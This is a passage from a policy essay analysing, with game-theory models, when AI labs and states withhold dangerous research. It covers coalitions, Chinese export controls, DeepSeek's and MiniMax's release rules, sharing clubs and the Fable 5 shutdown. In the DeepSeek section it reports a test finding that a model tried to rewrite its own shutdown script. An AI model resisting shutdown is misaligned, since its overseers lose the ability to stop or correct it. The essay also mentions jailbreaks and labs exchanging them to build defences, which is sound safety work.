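A breach of a pact not to publish is easy to see, so L is usually 1, though it can be larger if a laboratory releases a method in harmless-looking pieces. If dangerous results appear only once a year, the rival must also wait a year for its first chance to retaliate, and a start-up that may not survive that long has little reason to fear retaliation.

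### What breaks the arrangement

Conditional restraint works only if each laboratory could lose something later by publishing now. If both laboratories know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by publishing in it, so both will. Restraint in the round before then protects nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end does less damage but still lowers d. A laboratory that would otherwise have a d of 0.95, and sees a 30% chance each round that the race will end, has an effective d of about 0.67. That is enough to sustain restraint if its rival notices a breach after one round, but not after two. Laboratories that expect superintelligence within a few years may think this way.

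The gain from publishing one very valuable result can also exceed the loss from all the retaliation that follows. At d = 0.9, the loss from permanent retaliation is worth 4.5 today (0.5 × 0.9 / 0.1). A laboratory will therefore withhold ordinary results, which it would gain only 0.5 by publishing, but it will publish a result worth more than 4.5. A gain nine times the usual size is plausible for a start-up whose next funding round depends on a single model.

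Mistaken accusations can also end a pact. Suppose that in each round there is a 10% chance that one laboratory wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. For L = 1 the condition becomes d × 0.9 ≥ 0.5, which a patient laboratory easily meets. But a mistake ends the pact after ten rounds on average, even though both sides wanted to keep it. The laboratories could instead retaliate for two rounds and then return to silence. This more forgiving rule deters cheating if d + d² ≥ 1, which requires a d of about 0.62 instead of 0.5.

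Forgiveness works less well for publication than for most disputes. Countries that end a tariff war can remove the tariffs, but laboratories that have retaliated by publishing two attack methods can't make them secret again. Much of the harm also falls on uninvolved hospitals and banks. The retaliating laboratory also loses, getting −0.5 instead of 0 in each round of retaliation. After a breach, both sides would therefore prefer no retaliation, and a rival that expects this has less reason to hold back.

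Reversible retaliation would be better. For example, a laboratory could stop sharing safety findings with a cheater and resume later. It might also publish only what its rival has already published. That adds little harm, but it is a weak deterrent, because the rival loses only the advantage of having published alone.

### The smallest coalition worth joining

In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling studied groups in which each member does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. He defined k as the smallest number of members who would be better off cooperating together than if nobody cooperated, even if the rest did not join them.

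Take six laboratories that are capable of finding a dangerous result, one of which has just found it. Those in the coalition promise to withhold the result if they find it, and those outside publish as soon as they do. The rediscovery model, with each outside group having a 50% chance of success within a year, gives the following delays:

| Coalition members | Outside groups | Expected delay | Chance that a six-month fix finishes in time |
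|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 months | 18% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.3 months | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8 months | 35% |
| 4 | 2 | 8.7 months | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 17 months | 71% |
| 6 | 0 | No limit | 100% |

The second member adds less than a month, while the fifth adds almost nine months. Such coalitions therefore look disappointing at first, and people may abandon them just before they become useful.

Suppose each member laboratory loses credit and income worth as much to it as eight months of delay. A laboratory that withholds alone gets only 3.5 months of delay in return. In a coalition of three, each member still loses overall, but in a coalition of four, each gains slightly, so k is 4.

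A coalition of exactly four can hold together if its members agree to disband when anyone leaves. Each member then stays, because leaving would cut the delay from 8.7 months to zero. If the other three would continue regardless, a member would leave, because it would lose only 2.9 months of delay and avoid a sacrifice equivalent to eight. The threat to disband is credible because the remaining three would be better off publishing.

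The last outsider can demand large concessions for joining, because its membership is worth more to the others than anyone else's. It also has more to gain by publishing than it would if the other five published too, since it gets all the credit. The coalition would have the most trouble with an outsider that loses little from an attack, like the start-up with few customers.

### A few leaders and many followers

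These figures treat all six laboratories as equally capable. AI is closer to a field with a few leaders and many followers some months behind. Suppose there are three leaders and five followers, and no follower can find the result during the first six months. After that, each follower has the same chance as a leader, 50% per year.

| Who withholds | Chance that a six-month fix finishes in time | Expected delay |
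|---|---|---|
| One leader | 50% | 5.6 months |
| Two leaders | 71% | 7.1 months |
| All three leaders | 100% | 9.5 months |
| All three leaders and one follower | 100% | 10.3 months |
| All three leaders and four followers | 100% | 23 months |

If defenders need six months, the three leaders can give them that time without any follower's help. This is a good reply to the claim that restraint is pointless without China, at least while the leading American companies are about six months ahead. It holds only if followers can't get the result another way, such as by theft, and if the result is too hard for anyone but a leader to find that soon.

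If the defence takes 18 months, the same coalition has only a 3% chance of keeping the result secret long enough, because five followers have a year to look for it. If four of the five join the coalition, the chance rises to 50%. Chinese cooperation therefore matters most for slow repairs, such as replacing the cryptography in banks and hospitals.

The coalition could also try to keep the followers behind for longer. Doubling their lag to 12 months would add six months to the delay, while recruiting four followers would add almost 14 months. American export controls on chips may lengthen the lag, but they also give Chinese laboratories and their government less reason to join any coalition.

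### Beijing between openness and control

In 2026 there were signs that China might restrict its best models for reasons of its own. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce led meetings in June and early July with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as offences under the national security law. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed requiring a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones, and banning public release or foreign use of the most sensitive.

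Less than two weeks after news of the meetings, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that this settled the question. Webster (2026) disagreed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because the second of Xi's four points called for awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and Webster thought they had not yet decided how to balance the two. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said the government was weighing its models' competitiveness against security risks and controllability.

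Webster also infers that Beijing found the risks of releasing the weights of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since it could have stopped the companies from releasing them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, because the state watches domestic networks closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems are more likely to do so. If he is right, Beijing's willingness to restrict weights depends on h, the harm that China itself would suffer, and could grow without any American concession.

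The talks led to a formal proposal on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and requires exporters to register certain transfers while the rules are being finalized. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, or technology already made public in open-source releases or academic papers. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling access to a model abroad even if it could not freely transfer the weights.

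The ministry said it wanted the draft to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, put more weight on keeping core technology in the country. Only the first aim would favour an agreement with Washington.

In practice the controls looked mild at first. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The account also listed the thresholds for large models: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Meanwhile, Z.ai published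 the weights of its new GLM-5.3 online (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

### DeepSeek's conditional rule

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on when it will release weights. It amounts to a written form of conditional restraint, because the answer depends on what others have already released. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models that customers can use. It does this separately for four dangers, which are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the three levels:

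| Level | Compared with other models | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the closed frontier | Needs safeguards, tests without external filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Barred unless analysis shows a margin of safety |

According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the organisation Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% of tests with them. The unfiltered result matters because the model's weights do not include the filters on DeepSeek's website.

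The lowest level applies the argument that a dangerous ability is "already out there", but requires evidence. However, one developer with a looser policy can relax the rule for everyone who follows it. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 for hacking and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2 and needs the committee's approval. If Z.ai then releases an open model that scores 72, the DeepSeek model falls to L1 without having changed. If every developer had the same rule, and no committee approved exceptions, the open frontier would stay at 60.

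American companies don't affect DeepSeek's upper threshold by keeping weights private, because DeepSeek also counts closed models. If a company starts selling a better model, the threshold rises and a DeepSeek model can drop from L3 to L2, but if the company keeps the model entirely to itself, the threshold doesn't change. DeepSeek's policy would therefore partly reward an American decision not to sell a dangerous model, though nothing suggests that DeepSeek designed it for this purpose.

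Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies its policy. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish the full safety analyses of the strongest models. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's own management and teams, with outside experts when necessary. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. Still, each release is supposed to come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek assessed and its reasons for publishing, which other laboratories can compare with their own results.

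### MiniMax publishes attacks, then limits a model

MiniMax made two apparently contradictory decisions within two weeks. On 20 November, it published attacks on cryptographic schemes that an internal model had found. The model produced collisions in less than a second in Waterfall-256, a hash function once entered in an American standards competition. It also forged signatures by exploiting a mistake in an official implementation of the DRS signature scheme, where a programmer had typed one symbol instead of two. TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that the model also recovered 94 private keys in a public challenge, 55 of them in cases nobody had publicly solved.

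On 3 December MiniMax launched its new model, M4, online. Four days later its head of AI safety, Atom Li, explained to the South China Morning Post why the company had withheld parts of it. According to البيان's *لماذا قررت شركات صينية عدم الكشف عن أقوى تقنيات الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), an Arabic version of an AFP report, MiniMax had postponed releasing the weights because people might use them against the encryption that protects the internet. It had also restricted some of the model's abilities to selected partners, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had done with their own models. It is unclear whether the weights will include those abilities when MiniMax releases them.

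The November publication was not really a defection. TechNode points out that it concerned experimental designs, old competition entries and challenge problems, and did not establish an attack on widely used standards such as AES or RSA. Hardly anybody depends on the broken schemes, so h was close to zero and the usual reasons to publish outweighed it. A model that can find such attacks is much more dangerous than the attacks, because it could next be used to attack a cipher that people rely on. MiniMax published the results but kept the internal model private.

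The publication also showed American laboratories how good MiniMax's internal model is at this kind of work, so they can now infer more from the company's silence about ciphers in common use.

### Reciprocity, self-interest or state control

Neither company said it was restricting its models in return for American restraint. DeepSeek's policy was probably in preparation before OpenAI and Anthropic both announced a slowdown, which 程 reports happened two days before the policy appeared. The policy is 12 pages long and has its own committee, and DeepSeek had already commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation. MiniMax seems to have imitated the American example on restricted access rather than made a bargain.

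Commercial self-interest explains some of the change. CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* describes how MiniMax launched an earlier model, M2.7, without releasing its weights. It treats free models as a way to win customers, and one that companies need less as they mature. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October, so it too has more to protect. A company that delays releasing its best model's weights can sell access to the model without competing against free copies. But commercial reasons would not explain why MiniMax also restricted particular abilities that paying customers might want.

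State control could also explain the delay of M4. MiniMax gives the model's size as 2.74 trillion parameters, which is above the draft threshold of 2 trillion. The company had permission to release models openly in October, but it isn't clear that this covers a model it launched in December. No one has reported that officials ordered the delay, and they may not have needed to, because a company that expects its government to object has reason to hold back without being told.

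MiniMax's next steps may help distinguish these explanations. If it releases the weights unchanged after a few months of good sales, it probably withheld them to make money. If it first removes the code-breaking abilities, or waits until the internet has moved to newer cryptography, its stated concern becomes more convincing. A release soon after a government licence would suggest that Beijing was the reason for the delay. Reciprocity would be the best explanation only if MiniMax or DeepSeek changed course after an American laboratory published, or stopped publishing, something similar.

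If two of the five followers in the earlier example withhold their research, the expected delay after they catch up rises from 3.5 to 5.8 months, whatever their reasons. But their reasons make a large difference to how long the restraint will last. Commercial restraint ends when publishing becomes profitable again, and state control can end with a change of policy. An American laboratory has no means of prolonging either.

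Some followers will probably keep publishing anyway. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mixture of open and closed models. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, argues that frontier AI should be open to all, partly because many independent researchers find flaws faster than a small private team. The Next Web remarks that this view benefits his company, whose models spread abroad because they are free, but that the benefit doesn't make his argument wrong. Z.ai matters to a coalition because it has both a strong model and a reason to stay outside.

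### Unilateral, democratic, global

Amodei proposes building cooperation in three steps, though he says they need not happen strictly in this order. In the first, a company acts alone by admitting embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has done. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. His proposal concerns the pace of AI development, but the same sequence could apply to publication.

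The first step would not keep any result secret, but it would help the others by making it easier to notice when a company breaks a promise, which reduces L. Amodei also expects good practices to spread without threats. In his second essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may cite the practice merely to please Anthropic. The effect is also unlikely to reach companies that recruit from a different group of people, as most Chinese laboratories do.

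The second step corresponds to the coalition of leaders, which is enough when a defence can be ready before the followers catch up. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. The United States could at least begin this step without waiting for China.

Only the third step can protect a slow repair, but the earlier steps could make that step harder to take. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei answers worries about China partly by pointing to other ways of restraining it, and supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Such controls may preserve the lead that the coalition of leaders depends on. But Chinese officials and commentators already see calls for caution as an attempt to hold their country back, and a government that believes this will be slower to offer restraint in return.

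## Restricted sharing among allied laboratories and governments

The coalitions described so far only require members to withhold research, so an outsider gets the full benefit without joining. A sharing club also gives members something outsiders don't get, such as early warning of an attack or access to an unreleased model. A laboratory then has a selfish reason to join and something to lose if the others expel it.

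### What membership must be worth

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which a laboratory gains 0.5 per round by publishing while its rivals withhold. Suppose it belongs to a club whose exchanges are worth s to it in every round. If it starts publishing, the club expels it for good after L rounds, and the other members continue without it. With a discount factor of d, the laboratory does better by keeping quiet if

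s × d^L ≥ 0.5

At d = 0.9, membership must be worth at least 0.56 a round to deter a breach if the club responds after one round, 0.76 if it takes four and 1.77 if it takes twelve. The club can respond to an open publication at once, but it may not notice for years that a member is passing secrets to an outsider, so membership must be worth much more to deter leaks.

Expelling a laboratory from a sharing group is reversible, unlike publishing in retaliation, but the threat is weakest against the members that contribute most, because the others would lose the most research. In a group of three equal laboratories, if one were expelled, each of the others would lose half of what it receives.

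Companies that are behind usually learn more from sharing research than the leaders do. Membership in a sharing group therefore appeals most to companies such as start-ups with few customers, which have the most to gain by publishing. Leaders have less reason to admit them, because anything the leaders share may help a competitor. This probably explains why existing groups share information about threats and fixes but not training methods.

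### Admission, content, publication and leaks

Two kinds of member are useful. A laboratory that could find the result itself extends the delay by agreeing to keep quiet, and a software company or bank can repair systems. Any other member only adds to the risk of a leak.

A group of allied laboratories and governments can share some details of a result more widely than others. It might tell every member that a weakness exists and how to fix it, but show the attack only to the few engineers who need it to test the fix.

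Members also have to agree on who decides when to publish. If any of them may publish at will, the one least worried about the danger decides for everyone. If each has a veto, a member that profits from secrecy can keep a harmless result hidden indefinitely. One compromise is to publish the result on a set date unless a majority votes to extend the secrecy.

A group sharing research privately can trace leaks by giving each member a slightly different copy of a document. Varying five sentences, with two possible wordings for each, produces 32 versions, enough to tell 20 members apart. But two members who compare copies can find the differences, and a leaker who explains the research method in their own words leaves no such trace. If members can read the document only on a monitored server, the group has a record of who opened it and when.

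### The cost of size

If each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n members is 1 − 0.98^n.

| Members | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 6 | 11% | 30% |
| 20 | 33% | 70% |
| 50 | 64% | 95% |

The 2% risk is an assumption, and real members' risks would differ. One careless member with a 20% risk is more dangerous than ten members with a 2% risk each.

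Enlarging the group can still be worthwhile if the new members speed up the defence. Suppose six laboratories share a result revealing a flaw that takes six months to fix, and one outside rival has a 50% chance each year of finding the same result. The laboratories have a 67% chance of finishing the fix before the result leaks or the rival finds it. Admitting 14 software companies lowers that chance to 58% if they contribute nothing, but raises it to 76% if their help cuts the repair time to three months.

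### What existing clubs share

The best-known club is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information they may share with one another:

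- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to gain access to a model or manipulate it
- dangerous capabilities, such as help with hacking or with biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Such exchange suits results that are dangerous but have little commercial value. A laboratory that finds a jailbreak affecting everyone's models can get help with a defence without publishing the attack. However, the Forum has not said how much its members share, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few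 public details of how the exchange works. Outsiders can't tell whether members report their most serious problems or only the less embarrassing ones.

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Each company can see only the activity on its own service, so one that blocks a group of fraudulent accounts can help the others recognise the same customers. Chinese state media saw the cooperation as a sign of American "anxiety", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). All three companies lose business when a rival copies their models, so this exchange is weak evidence that they would share information when safety and profit conflict.

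Selective early access lets members use a model without showing them how to build it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected defenders in Project Glasswing. Later that month, another developer released new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

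Laboratories also report to the US government. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, consulted it about their cryptography findings. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to let government partners test important models before release, to notify officials of serious jailbreaks, and to show them its threat reports before publication. In a 2026 brief on sharing and incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum called for clearer legal protections for companies that volunteer such information.

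### How the United States cut off its allies' access to Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

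The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order denied allies an ability they could get from a Chinese model. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic was then still working with officials to restore access for Project Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad.

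Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An ally that had contributed to the model's safety lost access to it within days. The order's legal basis makes a repeat hard to rule out. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had told companies for years that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The department also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the ban worldwide.

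An American laboratory can't guarantee a foreign partner lasting access if the US government can cancel that access overnight. The episode may also discourage sharing among American companies. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and a finding by Amazon's researchers led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's product. Members that expect this to happen again have a reason to stop disclosing their weaknesses to one another. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could reduce the chance of a major response to a minor finding.

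In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, an American official said the controls had been effective in getting Anthropic to work with the administration. Officials were also considering a new body to vet AI models, possibly with other countries as members. Those countries would have reason to ask for a guarantee that would be hard for Washington to withdraw.

### The Quebec Agreement and the McMahon Act

British research helped persuade the United States in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, but by early 1943 the Americans were restricting what they told the British. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill signed the secret Quebec Agreement, which restored cooperation. Each country promised not to pass information about the project to anyone else without the other's consent. British scientists then joined the laboratory at Los Alamos.

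Three years later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. Its secrecy rules largely ended the exchange with Britain. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the Quebec Agreement. Roosevelt had died, and his promise to Churchill could not override an act of Congress.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb and tested one in 1952, even though the United States had withheld nuclear information from it. The Americans resumed extensive nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. An ally that wants a dependable sharing arrangement should therefore ask for a treaty or a statute, because a president's or a company's promise may not survive a change of policy.

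### Sharing in return for restraint

A club can also share technology with a rival in exchange for its restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period a state can do research, which costs 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. Research may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of leading to transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

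Under the proposed bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both return to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is certain to finish first, the laggard gets technology without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting.

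Each side's willingness to accept depends on the gap. In one of the paper's examples, the results are as follows.

| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Would share | Would hold back | Bargain |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Would hold back | Race |

Stafford and Trager use the term "Goldilocks effect" for how sharing depends on the gap between a leader and a laggard. A laggard that is too close thinks it can win, and one that is too far behind doesn't threaten the leader enough to make it share.

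A rough calculation shows why a leader far ahead refuses the bargain. In this example, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. Sharing a unit reduces the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a loss worth about 8.6 today at the paper's discount factor of 0.95. If the bargain collapsed, accidents in the laggard's research would reduce the leader's expected payoff by 0.25 per period. With ν = 0.4 and θ = 0.1, a leader far ahead takes an average of 25 periods to finish the race, so its total loss from accidents would be about 6, even without discounting. Sharing is worthwhile only if the leader also fears losing the race.

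The Goldilocks effect appears when the stakes of the race are high and ordinary discoveries are frequent and moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap is enough to prevent a race, because a rival that is far behind either accepts a bargain or gives up without one. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, both sides race regardless of the gap.

Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop racing when money would not. If the leader pays cash, the gap keeps growing until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. Hosted access to a model is more like cash, because the leader can cut it off, as Washington did with Fable 5, and leave the laggard no better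 able to build its own.

In some versions of the model, the bargain holds even if one side can't see whether the other is cheating. If the leader could hide its discoveries, for example, it can promise to share one unit of knowledge on a fixed schedule, and the laggard only has to check that the unit arrives.

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances and security guarantees also contributed to this restraint, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. The comparison therefore supports the idea that sharing technology can encourage restraint, but also shows that the shared technology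 can help a country break its promise.

### Could the bargain include China?

The model doesn't limit the bargain to friendly states, and Stafford and Trager wrote it with American and Chinese competition in mind. But they measure the gap in discoveries rather than time, so a Chinese lag of six to eight months isn't enough to tell whether the two countries are too close. Ordinary AI progress may also be so profitable that neither side would stop, whatever the gap. The biggest obstacle is that the laggard has to accept that its rival will reach transformative AI first, which Beijing is very unlikely to do.

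*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies another difficulty with any pact between the two countries to pause development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats would reach the agreed limit sooner each year, even if the gap in capability stayed the same. The pact holds only while the other country has time to respond to cheating.

A bargain about publication would require less. Chinese laboratories could continue their research but withhold the weights of models with dangerous hacking abilities. In return, American laboratories would give them early notice of software fixes and share better methods for testing safeguards. China could resume publishing if the Americans stopped sharing, and the GovAI bargain relies on the same kind of threat. The Americans would have to leave out anything that helps an attacker, such as a collection of jailbreaks for their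 own models.

Existing groups of allied laboratories and governments would be a poor place to begin sharing with China. The Frontier Model Forum helps its members stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models, and in July 2026 American officials were discussing ways to restrict Chinese access to the best models. A new channel limited to software fixes would face fewer objections. The precedent for anything more ambitious is mixed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, find that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival. But the American plan they studied, the Baruch Plan for atomic energy, failed because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on its terms.

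### Competition law, outsiders and spies

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint promise not to release a model could look like one. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of legal action can deter laboratories from cooperating on safety. The fear has some basis. ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported a case in September accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow development.

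An exemption from antitrust law has little support among specialists. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help, such as letters in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves considerable room for joint safety work. A group that exchanges warnings and fixes should face less legal risk than one whose members agree on what to release.

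Even a lawful club can entrench its member companies. Members learn about attacks first and may write the rules that newcomers must follow. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a standards body without government oversight. A club could reduce this advantage by admitting any company that meets published security requirements and by sharing attack warnings with small developers that don't qualify.

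The club is likely to leave out academics and poorer countries because they have little to trade. A hospital in Bangladesh may run the same software as one in Boston and benefit from the same patch, but it can't use Mythos 5 to check the systems it built itself. The club could publish fixes for everyone and admit some university researchers and national cyber-defence agencies. A twenty-first member with a 2% leak risk adds about 1.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak, which seems a reasonable risk to take to protect a country's hospitals.

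Spies are a harder problem, because if 20 allied laboratories each share one secret with all the others, a spy in the least secure laboratory gets 20 secrets instead of one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, and Britain did not arrest him until 1950. Dividing secrets among small groups of members would have limited what he could learn, but also how much British scientists could help.
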